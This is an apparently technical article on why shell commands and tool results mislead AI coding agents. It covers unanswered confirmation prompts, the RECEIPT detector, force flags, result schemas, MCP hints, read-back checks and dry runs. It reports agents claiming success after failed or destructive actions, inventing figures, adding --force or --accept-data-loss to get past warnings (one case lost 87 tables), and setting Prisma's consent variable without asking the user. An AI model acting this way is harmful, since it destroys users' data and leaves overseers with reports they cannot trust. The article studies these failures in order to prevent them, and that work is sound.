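| `rm notes.txt` | Asks first | Deletes the file |
| `rm -i notes.txt` | Asks first | Leaves the file and returns 0 |
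| `rm -f notes.txt` | Deletes the file | Deletes the file |

A person who types `rm notes.txt` at a terminal may be asked to confirm, but an agent that runs the same command with closed input deletes the file without being asked. If the agent uses `rm -i` instead, the file remains, but the command still returns status 0, which the agent can mistake for a successful deletion. The Open Group's standard allows this because it defines status 0 for `rm` as the deletion of all requested files except those for which the user didn't say yes, and reaching the end of the input doesn't count as a yes.

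### 158 questions and no replies

The *RECEIPT* study, cited for several figures in earlier sections, is mainly about this problem. Yang and colleagues tested what they call the return assumption, that each tool call returns within a limited time with the requested action finished. They collected 158 command lines from 77 programs that normally ask for a confirmation, a password, edited text or some other input. They ran each one three times with each kind of input, stopped it after eight seconds if necessary, and checked whether the requested action had happened. They did not test the 33 Windows commands with a terminal.

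| Outcome | Input closed (156 commands) | Open pipe (157) | Terminal (125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still waiting when stopped | 14 | 101 | 123 |
| Failed with a non-zero status | 81 | 35 | 0 |
| Returned 0 without acting | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Acted without the confirmation | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Finished normally without a reply | 31 | 13 | 2 |

At a terminal where nobody typed, almost every command hung. When input was closed, about half returned an error, which at least lets the agent know that something went wrong. But 18 commands (11.5%) returned zero, the code for success, without doing what the command line requested. `docker system prune` removed nothing, `rm -i` left the files in place, and `find -ok`, which asks before running a command on each file, skipped every file.

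Another 12 commands went ahead without the confirmation they normally prompt for. For example, `ssh-keygen` wrote a key with an empty passphrase, so anyone who gets a copy of the key file can use it.

Requests for passwords and other credentials were relatively safe, since 26 of the 32 failed with an error. Of the 47 commands that prompted for confirmation, 10 returned zero without acting and 5 acted anyway. Pagers, which show long text one screen at a time, all finished normally.

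Yang and colleagues chose these commands because they ask questions, so 11.5% is not an error rate for commands in general. No AI model took part in this test, so a better model wouldn't change the outcomes, but it might interpret them correctly. `rm` prints its question to standard error, and an agent that finds an unanswered "[y/N]" at the end of the output can work out what happened, unless it sent standard error to `/dev/null`.

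### What eight harnesses do

Yang and colleagues also tested how eight harnesses start commands on Linux. Without a terminal, as in an automated job, seven of them closed the input of an ordinary command. The exception was Terminus 2, which types its commands into a terminal session. When a user starts the harness from a terminal window, the harnesses differ more:

| Harness | Input of a command | At the time limit |
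|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Closed | Moves the command to the background after 120 seconds |
| Codex CLI | Closed | The tool call returns after 10 seconds |
| Gemini CLI | A terminal of its own | Ends the command after 300 idle seconds |
| OpenCode | Closed | Ends the command after 120 seconds |
| mini-SWE-agent | The user's terminal | Ends the command after 30 seconds |
| Goose | Closed, but the command can reach the user's terminal | No limit |
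| Aider | A terminal of its own | No limit |
| Terminus 2 | A tmux session | No limit |

Even a single harness may treat commands differently. Claude Code leaves the input open as a pipe if the command contains a here-document, a block of text written into the command. In the study's production logs, 18.5% of Claude Code's bash calls contained a here-document.

Claude Code also sets `git`'s editor to `true`, a command that does nothing, so `git` continues as if the user had approved the text and closed the editor. This prevents a hang when a commit needs a message. But `git rebase -i` rewrites a project's history from a list the user is supposed to edit, and in the tests this setting let it merge one commit into another without review.

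The return assumption can fail even when a command asks no question. In a test on Windows, Codex CLI ended a 100-second program after 10 to 14 seconds, but the agent reported that the program was "still running". Claude Code ended a 150-second program within six seconds because the sub-agent that had started it in the background had finished its work. Neither the sub-agent nor the main agent received a notice.

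### How often agents meet a question

Yang and colleagues searched 89,047 public records of agent runs, mostly from tests of bug fixing and terminal work, and found 1,345 calls that waited for input. A quarter of these (339) were waiting on the same prompt from Corepack, a JavaScript tool that asks for permission before it downloads the package manager pnpm. Another 127 came from `git`, with causes such as password prompts, user name prompts and open pagers.

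Two of the three collections contain more than 2.3 million shell calls between them, so an agent rarely meets such a question, though the chance is higher over a long job. Calls that were unfinished when the harness checked were also more common in harnesses with terminals (about 6%) than in those with pipes (0.7%), but these figures include programs that were just slow.

The researchers then replayed 123 of the waiting commands in their original test environments, and 70 waited again. Closing the input ended all 70 waits, and 41 of these commands returned zero. Twelve of the 41 had not done their work, in addition to the six mentioned earlier whose failure was hidden by a pipe. These replays are better evidence than the catalog that false returns affect commands agents really write. But none of the 28 tasks behind the 70 waits required an action that first asked for confirmation, so the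 public tests couldn't show whether a skipped confirmation leads an agent to make a false claim.

The six developers' production logs are better evidence about slow jobs than about commands that ask questions. All six worked at one company, where they used Claude Code and Codex to build and run a document-review product. The harness cut off only 81 of their roughly 53,000 shell calls at a time limit, and 27 of those were loops the agent had written to wait for a build or a similar job.

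### Tasks with a hidden question

Because the public tests lacked such cases, Yang and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same instructions and the same final check, which the agent never sees. The necessary command runs without a question in the control task, but a small change makes it ask first in the trap task. In one pair, the agent has to delete old log files, and `rm` is an alias for `rm -f` in the control and `rm -i` in the trap.

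The false report described at the start of the first section came from another trap. The agent has to add a column to a database without losing any rows. In the trap, an extra column makes the migration script ask whether to rebuild the database. If input is closed, the script rebuilds it and destroys the rows.

Five models each attempted the first 15 traps three times in mini-SWE-agent, a small research harness. The table also includes RECEIPT, the researchers' repair, which detects the question, stops the command and reports this to the agent. The third row shows the results when the agent gets only a one-line notice that the command was interrupted.

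| Input connection | Successes (of 225) | False successes | Median time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 153 | 34 | 53 s | 4.4 million |
| Plain terminal | 158 | 28 | 105 s | 10.4 million |
| RECEIPT, short notice only | 162 | 20 | 66 s | 7.8 million |
| RECEIPT, full report | 176 | 9 | 62 s | 7.9 million |

With the full report, false successes fell from 34 to 9, a 73.5% drop. The researchers stress that RECEIPT used 24.4% fewer tokens than a plain terminal, but it used about 80% more than closed input, which is the usual arrangement. An operator who switches from closed input would therefore pay more for more reliable results.

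Some simpler remedies did little with closed input. Telling Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to verify the goal before finishing raised its successes only from 33 to 35 of 45 and reduced its false successes from six to five. A classifier in the style of Advani's, which read the transcripts afterwards, caught six of the 34 false successes when it could flag a tenth of the runs. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had 41 successes and two false successes with a plain terminal and a text message about the wait, compared with 40 and one with RECEIPT. RECEIPT's main advantage over the plain terminal with a message was speed, with a median of 51 seconds instead of 109.

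The way a harness connects input can also change how models rank. With three more models added, Llama-3.3-70B ranked seventh of eight with closed input and third with a plain terminal. The exact ranks mean little, because only four runs separated second place from fifth at the terminal. But the same model solved 32 of 45 traps with the terminal, up from 25 with closed input, and made four false claims, down from 14. Published comparisons of agents should therefore state how the harness handled input.

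All eight models are old by now, seven from 2024 and one from January 2025. A current model may notice an unanswered question more often, or prevent it by using the right option. The tasks also contain far more traps than ordinary work does. The fall from 34 to 9 is good evidence that information about a waiting program helps an agent, but we can't tell from it how many errors the repair would prevent in normal use.

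### How RECEIPT detects a waiting program

It is hard to predict which commands will ask when the predictor wasn't trained on the program, although prediction would be a simpler solution. The researchers tried it with 4,855 commands. On programs outside the training data, the best predictor reached an average precision of only 0.48 for waits on a pipe and 0.40 at a terminal, where 1 is perfect. Whether `rm` asks can depend on an alias or a file's permissions, which the command line doesn't show.

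Another simple method is to stop any command that stays silent for too long. But a program may be silent because it is calculating or waiting for a website. A one-second limit wrongly ended 82 of 119 commands that weren't waiting for input.

RECEIPT instead leaves the input open and uses information from the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program can't read its input directly. It makes a system call, and the kernel keeps track of the call and of the files, pipes or terminals it involves. Ten times a second, RECEIPT looks up this information for every thread (a line of execution within a program) that the command has started. A thread *t* may be waiting for the agent if

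cand(*t*) ⇔ *s* ∈ *S* and *D* ∩ *C* ≠ ∅ and *D* ∩ *F* = ∅

Here *s* is the system call where the thread has stopped, and *S* is the set of calls that wait for input. *D* is the set of sources the thread is waiting on. At least one of them must belong to *C*, the inputs that RECEIPT controls, and none may belong to *F*, the sources that someone else could supply, such as a network connection. A program waiting for a website fails the last condition, so RECEIPT leaves it alone.

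RECEIPT reports a wait if the condition holds for a second while the command prints nothing and the thread uses almost no processor time. The report names the program, quotes its last line of output as the question, and warns that anything the command did earlier is unverified. RECEIPT can also use the terminal's settings to tell a password request, which hides the typing, from an ordinary question.

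Password prompts often read directly from the terminal, so a detector that checks only standard input can miss them. An earlier detector from the AI company DeepSeek works this way. In a comparison on 120 commands, RECEIPT found 37 waits that DeepSeek's detector missed, and missed one that DeepSeek's found.

At a terminal, RECEIPT reported 102 of the 120 commands (85%) and raised no false alarms on the 119 others. Of the 18 commands it didn't report, 15 finished or acted without waiting when RECEIPT started them, so there was no wait to detect. The other three were `npm` commands that kept drawing a moving symbol while they waited, so their output never stopped. A command that acts without waiting can still do harm, and no detector of waits will stop it. Of the ten Linux commands that skipped their confirmation when input was closed, RECEIPT reported only five.

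The full report was also less useful to the three models added for the ranking. It cut their false successes from 33 with closed input to nine. But they did slightly better with the one-line notice, with six false successes and 102 completed tasks instead of 94. For these models, most of the benefit seems to have come from stopping the command promptly.

### Why keystrokes need an order

A harness that types into a terminal can also answer a question by accident. Terminus 2 lets the agent send several lines at once, such as a command to start the database migration followed by `cd ..` to leave the folder. If the migration script is waiting for an answer when the second line arrives, it receives `cd ..` as the answer. In the test, the script then rebuilt the database.

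RECEIPT prevents this by holding back a keystroke until

*c* = |*E*| and (*r* = blocked ⇒ *seen*)

*E* is the list of reports so far and *c* is the number the agent has read, so the first part means the agent has read them all. The second part means that if a program is blocked waiting for input, the agent has seen its question. In the migration task, RECEIPT held the `cd ..` and showed the agent the question, and the agent answered `n`.

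RECEIPT could also make the reverse mistake of stopping a program before it receives the right answer, which the agent may have already sent in the same batch. The program may also exit by itself after RECEIPT detects a wait but before RECEIPT acts. Ordinary tests can easily miss these timing problems, so the researchers used a model checker, which works through every possible order of events in a simplified description of the system. Five of seven forbidden sequences could occur without RECEIPT's rules, and none could occur with them. This verifies the rules for ordering events, but not whether the detector correctly identifies a waiting program.

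With RECEIPT, Terminus 2 completed all 25 traps, compared with 17 without it and 20 with the one-line notice. The test used one model and one attempt per task. RECEIPT's makers also wrote the benchmark, which may favour their repair, so they wrote the last ten task pairs after they had stopped changing the detector. With RECEIPT, the agent completed all ten.

The detector also runs in the company's own product, where its checks take about half a millisecond or less per call. That is fast enough to use, but the product's logs don't measure whether the detector reduces false claims.

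### Flags that answer in advance

Most developers deal with these questions more simply, by adding an option that answers them beforehand. `apt install -y` agrees to install packages, and `docker system prune --force` skips the confirmation. Prasad and colleagues recommend in their guide that a program ask questions only at a terminal, and elsewhere fail and name the option that supplies the answer. This turns a hang or a false return into a clean failure, and it works very well for a harmless question, such as Corepack's about pnpm.

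Agents learn to use such options routinely. *Endless Terminals* (2026), a system for training models on terminal tasks, instructs the model to use non-interactive flags. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, 2026) examines 1.53 million skills, which are files of reusable instructions that people write for agents, and estimates that about one in seventeen contains an instruction that reduces human oversight. Of these instructions, 70% apply unconditionally and a third work through flags such as `--yes`. Many are probably harmless, since a common example, `npx -y`, only skips the confirmation before downloading a package.

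When a command is destructive, the flag that skips the question also removes a safeguard. Laravel, which makes a framework for web applications, tells customers to add `--force`, if they are comfortable with the risk, when a database change fails because users can't answer the production warning in its web console. In *Antigravity Issue*, a thread about commands that hang in Google's coding agent, one user recommends `--accept-data-loss` so that the command "doesn't wait for user input". This is risky because the option also permits the tool to delete data.

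The `--force` flag does different things in different commands. In `docker system prune`, it skips the confirmation question. In `rm`, it also hides errors about missing files, which is how the misspelled `credentails.json` went unnoticed. In `git push`, it can overwrite other people's work. An agent that adds `--force` only to skip a question may also hide an error or overwrite someone's work.

Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, objects to error messages that name the flag for bypassing a warning. Madden works for Prisma, a maker of database tools. Older versions of its software printed "Use the --accept-data-loss flag to ignore the data loss warnings", and an agent trying to get a successful exit status will tend to add the flag. Madden blames this for the loss of 87 tables in a case where the user had asked for a small change and the project's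 settings pointed to the live database. The account is partly an advertisement for Prisma's new version, but it raises a serious objection to Prasad and colleagues' rule.

For severe actions, such as deleting a whole server, the guide instead recommends that the program make the user type the server's name or pass it in an option such as `--confirm="name-of-thing"`. This would help an agent that mistakes a live database for a test one, because the name it supplies wouldn't match. But if the error message contained the right name, the agent could copy it and delete the database anyway.

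In Prisma's new version, if a change would destroy data and nobody is there to answer, the tool refuses to make the change and lists the exact operations, such as removing a particular column. The `-y` option then approves only the operations in the current plan, whereas `--accept-data-loss` approved whatever the tool deleted. But an agent can still add `-y` on the first attempt, before it has seen any list.

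Some questions can't be answered safely in advance. The bug report *Cursor cant deal with drizzle db:generate?* describes a prompt from the database tool Drizzle Kit about whether a table called `classes` was new or a renamed version of an older one. A rename keeps the existing rows, while deleting the old table and creating a new one loses them. A `--yes` flag can't answer this prompt, because it isn't a yes-or-no question and the answer depends on what the developer intended. The agent couldn't reply, so it bypassed the tool and wrote the database change by hand.

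To bring the user back into the process, Prisma (2025) added a check in version 6.15 that detects when a popular agent such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Cursor runs Prisma's command-line tool. If the agent tries `prisma migrate reset --force`, which wipes the database, the tool blocks the command and prints instructions for the agent to explain the danger and ask the user for explicit consent. According to Prisma's documentation, the agent then sets a variable named `PRISMA_USER_CONSENT_FOR_DANGEROUS_AI_ACTION` and runs the command again.

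The agent could also set that variable without asking anyone. Prisma says the agent should show the question to the user instead, but the tool can't verify that it did. The refusal probably still prevents some accidents, because it interrupts an agent that added `--force` out of habit and shows it what the command would destroy.

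## Explicit errors and results that say what was done

Most commands, whether they succeed or fail, give an agent much less information than Prisma's list of refused operations. One proposed fix is to return an explicit result listing what the caller requested, what changed, what did not, and whether the command is safe to run again. This would give the agent much more detail than SWE-agent's message that a silent command "ran successfully".

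### One failed move, field by field

Suppose a folder contains `april.csv` and a file called `archive`, which holds March's figures because of an earlier mistaken move. An agent runs `mkdir archive` to create an archive folder for `april.csv`. On Linux, the command prints "cannot create directory 'archive': File exists" and returns 1. It prints the same message when `archive` is a folder, so the agent may well conclude that the folder already exists. It then runs `mv april.csv archive`, which replaces March's figures with April's, prints nothing and returns 0.

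With explicit results, the agent would receive something like this:

| Field | `mkdir archive` | `mv april.csv archive` |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | Create a folder called `archive` | Move `april.csv` to `archive` |
| Changed | Nothing | Renamed `april.csv` to `archive`, replacing an existing file |
| Not done | Created no folder, because a file has that name | Nothing |
| Retry | Harmless, but will fail until the file has another name | Harmless, but will fail because `april.csv` is gone |

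The `mkdir` result would probably prevent the loss, because the agent would learn that `archive` is a file before moving anything. The `mv` result comes too late to save March's figures, but the agent could still tell the user and stop before moving May's. The "Not done" field for `mv` is empty because `mv` can't detect that the agent meant a folder, so the agent has to spot the mistake in the "Changed" field.

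Some commands can already report part of this. On Linux, `mv -v` prints `renamed 'april.csv' -> 'archive'` in this case, and `renamed 'april.csv' -> 'archive/april.csv'` if `archive` is a folder. The output doesn't show whether `mv` replaced an existing file. `rm -fv` prints a line for each file it removes, so an agent that misspelled `credentials.json` would notice that the line was missing.

The retry field needs an "unknown" value as well as yes and no, because a tool can't always determine whether a retry is safe. Dify, a platform for building AI applications, for example, has a `run app` command that starts a job on a server. If the command fails partway through, it can't detect whether the server has already started the job. By default it doesn't send the request again, since a second run could repeat whatever the first one did.

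### Exit codes for retries

CLI Agent Spec is an attempt to standardise such results for command-line tools. It lists 74 ways in which commands fail agents and 158 requirements to prevent them, and also covers the pipeline problems described earlier. A review, also titled *CLI Agent Spec*, on API Evangelist, a site about software interfaces, describes the spec as one person's work, begun in March 2026.

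Under these rules, every command returns its output as JSON, a text format with named fields. The fields are always `ok`, `data`, `error`, `warnings` and `meta`, so an agent doesn't have to interpret free text to find out whether the command worked. The exit status, from 0 to 13, also indicates how much the command changed and whether a retry makes sense. These are some of the values in CLI Agent Spec's *Schema* for exit codes:

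| Status | Meaning | Side effects | Retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Success | Complete | Not needed |
| 1 | General error | Unknown | Depends |
| 2 | Partial failure | Partial | No |
| 3 | Invalid argument | None | Yes, after correcting it |
| 5 | Not found | None | No |
| 6 | Conflict | None | No |
| 10 | Timeout | Partial | Yes, after a wait |
| 12 | Service unavailable | None | Yes, after a wait |

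With this table, `npm install` could return 5, 6 and 12 for the three failures that it now reports as 1.

It would help less with the failed move. `mkdir archive` would return 6, which correctly indicates that nothing changed. But the table's advice for resolving a status 6 conflict is to "delete, rename, or bump version", and an agent that chose to delete the file would lose March's figures. `mv` would return 0, indicating that its side effects were complete, whether it moved April's file into a folder or overwrote another file with it.

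The project's pages also contradict each other. The table marks a timeout as retryable despite partial side effects, but CLI Agent Spec's *Schema* for individual commands forbids that combination. In the table, status 3 guarantees that nothing happened, but in CLI Agent Spec's *Exit Codes & Status Signaling* it means the operation failed midway. That page's sample code also treats a command that returns 0 but sets `ok` to false as a failure, while the table's page advises the agent to treat it as a success. Given the false returns described in earlier sections, failure seems the safer assumption.

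Other developers have proposed similar ideas in different formats. *Designing CLI Tools for AI Agents* (Balić, 2026) proposes that each failure include an error class, a code, a retry field and a hint about what to try next. Protean's *CLI conventions* defines its own result format and exit codes for one software framework. Octolens's command-line tool uses exit code 10 for errors that an agent must never retry automatically, whereas CLI Agent Spec advises waiting and retrying after a 10. It is therefore risky for an agent to assume that a code means the same thing in different tools, and a field with a name like `retryable` is harder to misread.

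There is little evidence so far that CLI Agent Spec works, and API Evangelist found no independent implementation. The project's benchmark gives a model five tasks, once with a tool that follows the rules and once with one that doesn't. Over three rounds, the model succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts with the compliant tool and 8 of 15 with the other. The compliant tool used 25% to 47% fewer tokens in total, but on one task its use ranged from 5% fewer to 135% more. The gain in correct answers is encouraging, but the benchmark has only five tasks, and the project designed it.

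### Hints in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call outside tools, has much wider support. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and a Linux Foundation body took it over that December, according to CLI Agent Spec's *Alternative Solutions Landscape*.

In the current version of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026, a tool reports a failure by setting a field called `isError` and adding a message that the model can act on, such as "Invalid departure date: must be in the future" (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The notes for an earlier version had already clarified that invalid inputs should be reported this way so that the model can correct them (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A tool that needs more information can return its question as a result,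 and the harness then repeats the call with the answer. This avoids the hangs described in the previous section.

The protocol also lets a tool's author describe the tool's behaviour in advance with four hints. A post on the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), gives their defaults, which assume the worst:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
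| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may delete or overwrite something | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside systems | True |

The most common use is to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. A harness might run a read-only tool immediately but show a warning before running `delete_file`.

These hints describe the tool, not what a particular call did. They also suit shell commands badly, because one shell tool can run both `ls` and `rm`, so its author has to mark the whole tool as destructive. According to Model Context Protocol, the group that works on hints is still considering whether to add similar notes to a tool's responses.

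A server could also give a false hint, such as marking a tool as read-only when it deletes files, so a harness must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When the designers discussed the idea, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a harness could use a hint that it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer thought harnesses should ignore hints from untrusted servers. The designers left it up to each harness how much weight to give such hints.

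Developers have adopted the hints much less consistently than the protocol. Many servers omit them, and the protocol's own example server had them on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026 (olaservo, 2026, *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*). According to the blog post, no harness displayed the hints in its approval prompts in March 2026. The post includes no measurements of whether hints prevent mistakes.

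CLI Agent Spec's comparison notes that MCP has no standard field for whether a retry is safe and no standard way to report a partly finished job. Tool authors can add both, since the protocol lets them publish an output schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a tool returns.

### Valid answers to a different question

A result can follow its schema perfectly and still mislead the agent. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, demonstrate this with web interfaces that agents use to search commercial databases. They searched one such database for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees:

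| Seniority | Company size | Results |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | Left out | 160,884 |

All four calls returned a success status and well-formed data. The second found nobody because the service recognises only `vp`. The third returned vice presidents at companies of every size because the service ignored a size range written with a hyphen instead of a comma.

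Li and colleagues then tested 71 search fields from 27 vendors, comparing each field's results for a valid value, a slightly altered value and no value. Some fields had machine-checkable rules, such as a list of allowed terms in the schema, while others had rules described only in prose. After excluding altered values that the services interpreted correctly, silent failures occurred in 0 of 111 cases with machine-checkable rules and 44 of 61 cases with prose rules.

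The contrast is less surprising because Li and colleagues reached the vendors through an intermediary, Monid, whose software checks each request against the schema. Monid raised 110 of the 111 errors before the request reached a vendor. The zero is therefore mainly evidence that a checker can reject what its rules forbid. The 44 silent failures are more informative, because those requests did reach the vendors. The researchers are affiliated with Monid and tested only cheap, read-only searches.

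Their experiment with twelve language models is better evidence that the schema matters. One field accepted at least 18 department names, but its description gave only one example, "executive". The researchers phrased the tasks in ordinary English, and in all 88 attempts the model chose a term the service didn't recognise. When they listed the accepted terms in the schema, this happened in 0 of 89 attempts.

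The models rarely recovered from an empty result. In 94 runs that ended with zero rows, they tried another value only 11 times and never found one that worked. In 41% of the runs they told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% they invented a figure.

The same thing can happen at the command line, as when `find photos -name '*.jpg'` misses the `.JPG` files. CLI Agent Spec's *Guide* to Unix conventions recommends returning an empty list instead of silence, but an empty list would be just as misleading here. A schema can't list every valid file name either. A result that included what the command had searched for would help more, such as "0 of 312 files match `*.jpg`, case-sensitive".

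### Reading back the result

Until tools return better results, an agent can read the disk after each change, as Gupta proposed. This check, called a read-back, works even with commands that print nothing. In the example with March's figures, `test -d archive` would have returned 1 after the failed `mkdir`, because `archive` was a file.

The best evidence for read-back comes from Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026). In *Experience Rot*, they studied what happens when a tool changes without notice. They built a small calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for participants was `attendees` in one version and `guests` in the other.

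An agent completed a task on one version of the service. The researchers then switched to the other version and gave the agent a similar task. If the agent used the old field name, the service ignored it, returned `"accepted": true` and stored an event without participants. The agent could look up the current documentation or read the stored event at any time. A program checked the stored data at the end.

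Agents with no earlier task succeeded in 88–100% of runs when the documentation was complete. Agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 26–49%, and in 347 of their 348 failures they told the user that the task was done. In the tests where the tool definition listed its current fields or value ranges, Xu and colleagues recorded what happened after an agent had written in the outdated way:

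| After the outdated write | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read back the result | 94 | 3 |
| The agent did not | 1 | 183 |

This isn't a randomised comparison, because the agents chose whether to check. Qwen3.8-Flash read back after every write, while MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Inkling never did. Based on the paper's rates for each model, Qwen3.8-Flash alone accounts for roughly half of the 97 runs with a read-back. Part of the difference could therefore come from how well each model corrects errors rather than from checking.

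An agent that receives `"accepted": true` and doesn't check the result has no reason to correct anything, which explains the failures without a read-back. It is less clear whether a model that never checks would correct its errors if made to check.

Xu and colleagues tested this as well. They gave all six models the same tasks under several conditions, so the models no longer chose the condition. These are the results with outdated experience and complete documentation:

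| What the researchers added | Success | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 4.0 |
| A notice that the service had changed | 50% | 3.9 |
| The stored object in every response | 79% | 4.6 |
| An instruction to read back and correct | 91% | 6.5 |

The instruction raised success from 5% to 81% for MiniMax-M3 and from 38% to 98% for Inkling. Models that don't check on their own can evidently benefit from a check. When the documentation left out what the values meant, the instruction raised overall success from 23% to 69%.

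The third row shows a direct test of an explicit result, because the service returned what it had stored. This raised success by about 34 percentage points and added less than one model call per task. But an explicit result helps only if the model compares it with the request, and in 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received an object with the wrong contents and did nothing about it.

The services were simple, with one changed detail each, and the agents used structured tools instead of a shell. In the *RECEIPT* study, telling an older model to verify its goal had helped very little. The instruction from Xu and colleagues may have worked better because it told the agent to read the stored state, and each service had a tool for that.

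Agents also seem to learn to check their work from examples. When Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's own earlier task with a handwritten one that included reading the result back, 84% of runs copied the check and 88% succeeded. People who write instructions for agents could include such a check in every sample command.

### What checking costs and misses

An obvious objection to reading back is that it takes more model calls. Agents told to read back needed 6.5 calls per task, compared with 2.9 for agents whose experience was still valid. With incomplete documentation, they needed 10.6. Some of the extra calls corrected mistakes, so checking a command that worked should take fewer.

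In a shell, an agent can often make a change and check it in one tool call. For example, `mv -n april.csv archive/; ls -l archive/` tries to move the file and then lists the folder. The line returns the exit status of `ls`, not `mv`, so the agent has to read the listing. An agent can also check only the changes that would be hard to reverse.

A tool's report can be wrong. If a program copies the "Changed" field from the request instead of reading the disk, it will report three moved files even when one overwrote another. The reply `"accepted": true` in the calendar test was accurate, since the service had accepted the request, but it contained no information about the participants. A read-back is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what the program reports.

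But an agent can read back the wrong place, as the Cursor agent did when it tested its target folder after the loss of the C: drive. To detect that kind of damage, an agent also has to check something that should have survived, such as a neighbouring folder.

A read-back can also repeat the original mistake. If altered quotation marks did send Gupta's files to the top of the drive, `dir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` would probably have listed them all from the same wrong folder, as if the move had worked. But `dir` prints the full path of the folder it lists, so Gemini could still have noticed that the folder was at `C:\anuraag_xyz project`, not on the desktop.

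## Dry runs and checks before a command runs

An agent that checks a folder after running a command can see that April's spreadsheet has replaced March's, but by then March's figures are gone. To prevent this loss, the agent has to find the mistake before it runs the command. Many tools offer a dry run, which shows what a command would do without doing it. A separate program can also check the text of a command before the shell receives it.

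### Simulations, saved plans and server checks

"Dry run" and "preview" can mean different things. The simplest is a simulation, in which the tool does its usual work but prints each change instead of making it. `rsync -n` lists the files it would copy, `git clean -n` lists the untracked files it would delete, and `make -n` prints the commands it would run to build a program. The tool doesn't save these results, so when the agent repeats the command without `-n`, the tool starts again from whatever is on the disk at that moment.

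Terraform, a tool for setting up servers and other cloud resources, can preview changes, save them and apply them later. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains that `terraform plan` reads the current state of the resources, compares it with a configuration file and proposes a list of changes. With `-out=tfplan`, Terraform saves the list in a file, and `terraform apply tfplan` makes those changes. phoenixNAP's *terraform plan Command* shows that Terraform prints "(known after apply)" in place of values that don't exist yet, such as the address of a new server.

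An agent using Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, can add `--dry-run=server` to a `kubectl` command. The server then fills in missing settings, checks the request against its rules and returns the result without storing it, according to Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019). The agent learns whether the server would accept the request, but not whether the program would run. If the request misspells the program's image name `nginx` as `ngnix`, the server will normally accept it, and the error appears only when a machine tries to download the image.

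Many everyday commands have no dry run at all, including `rm`, `mv` and `cp` on Linux. Prasad and colleagues list `-n` as the usual short form of `--dry-run`, but it has other meanings too:

| Command | Effect of `-n` |
|---|---|
| `rsync`, `make`, `git clean`, `git push` | Previews the changes |
| `mv`, `cp` | Moves or copies the file, but never replaces an existing one |
| `git commit` | Saves the commit and skips the project's own checks |
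| `kubectl` | Selects the group of resources to work on |

An agent that adds `-n` to `mv` expecting a dry run will still move the file. The long form `--dry-run` is safer, because a tool without that option usually stops with an error.

### PowerShell's -WhatIf

PowerShell comes closer than Unix to having one preview option for everything. Most of its built-in commands that change something accept `-WhatIf`. For example, `Remove-Item -Path * -WhatIf` prints a line like this for each file:

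`What if: Performing the operation "Remove File" on target "C:\Temp\myfile1.txt".`

The line contains the full path after PowerShell has expanded the wildcard, so an agent could use it to catch many of the path errors described earlier.

Marquette, in *Everything you wanted to know about ShouldProcess*, explains how the option works. The author of a function puts a call to `ShouldProcess` just before each change:

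`if ($PSCmdlet.ShouldProcess($file.Name)) { $file.Delete() }`

Normally, `ShouldProcess` returns true and the function deletes the file. With `-WhatIf`, `ShouldProcess` prints the description and returns false, so the function skips the deletion. Checks earlier in the function still run, so the user also sees any errors they raise.

The author must also declare `SupportsShouldProcess` at the top of the function. This makes PowerShell accept `-WhatIf`, but doesn't prevent any changes by itself. *Implementing ShouldProcess For Your Functions* (2018) warns about authors who copy the declaration without understanding it. The result of adding `-WhatIf` therefore depends on how somebody wrote the code:

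| What the agent runs with `-WhatIf` | Result |
|---|---|
| A built-in command such as `Remove-Item` | Previews the change |
| A function that declares support and only calls built-in commands | Previews the change |
| A function that declares support but calls `$file.Delete()` without the check | Deletes the file |
| A function in one script module that calls a function in another | May make the change |
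| A basic function that declares nothing | Runs normally and treats `-WhatIf` as extra input |

In the fourth case, script modules (files of reusable PowerShell functions) don't inherit the preview setting from each other. Marquette considers this very dangerous, because two modules can each preview correctly on their own but fail to do so when one calls the other. He recommends passing the setting explicitly in every call.

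The `-Force` option can also bypass a preview. If a command's code contains `if ($Force -or $PSCmdlet.ShouldProcess(...))`, a call with both `-Force` and `-WhatIf` makes the change, because `-Force` causes PowerShell to skip `ShouldProcess`. Marquette warns authors against this pattern, which would be especially bad for an agent that routinely adds `-Force`.

An agent can set `$WhatIfPreference` to true to preview PowerShell commands throughout a session. But separate programs such as `git` and `cmd.exe` ignore this setting, so it wouldn't have stopped the `rmdir` commands that erased whole drives.

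### When the real run differs from the preview

Even an accurate preview can go out of date. Suppose `git clean -n` lists two temporary files, and the user then saves some notes in the same folder. If the agent now runs `git clean -f`, Git deletes the notes as well.

A saved Terraform plan reduces this risk because Terraform makes only the changes in the file. HCP Terraform, the hosted version, also discards a saved plan if Terraform's record of the resources has changed since the plan was made, according to HashiCorp's *modes and options*. But if a colleague changes a server through the cloud provider's website, Terraform's record stays the same, so this check probably wouldn't catch the change.

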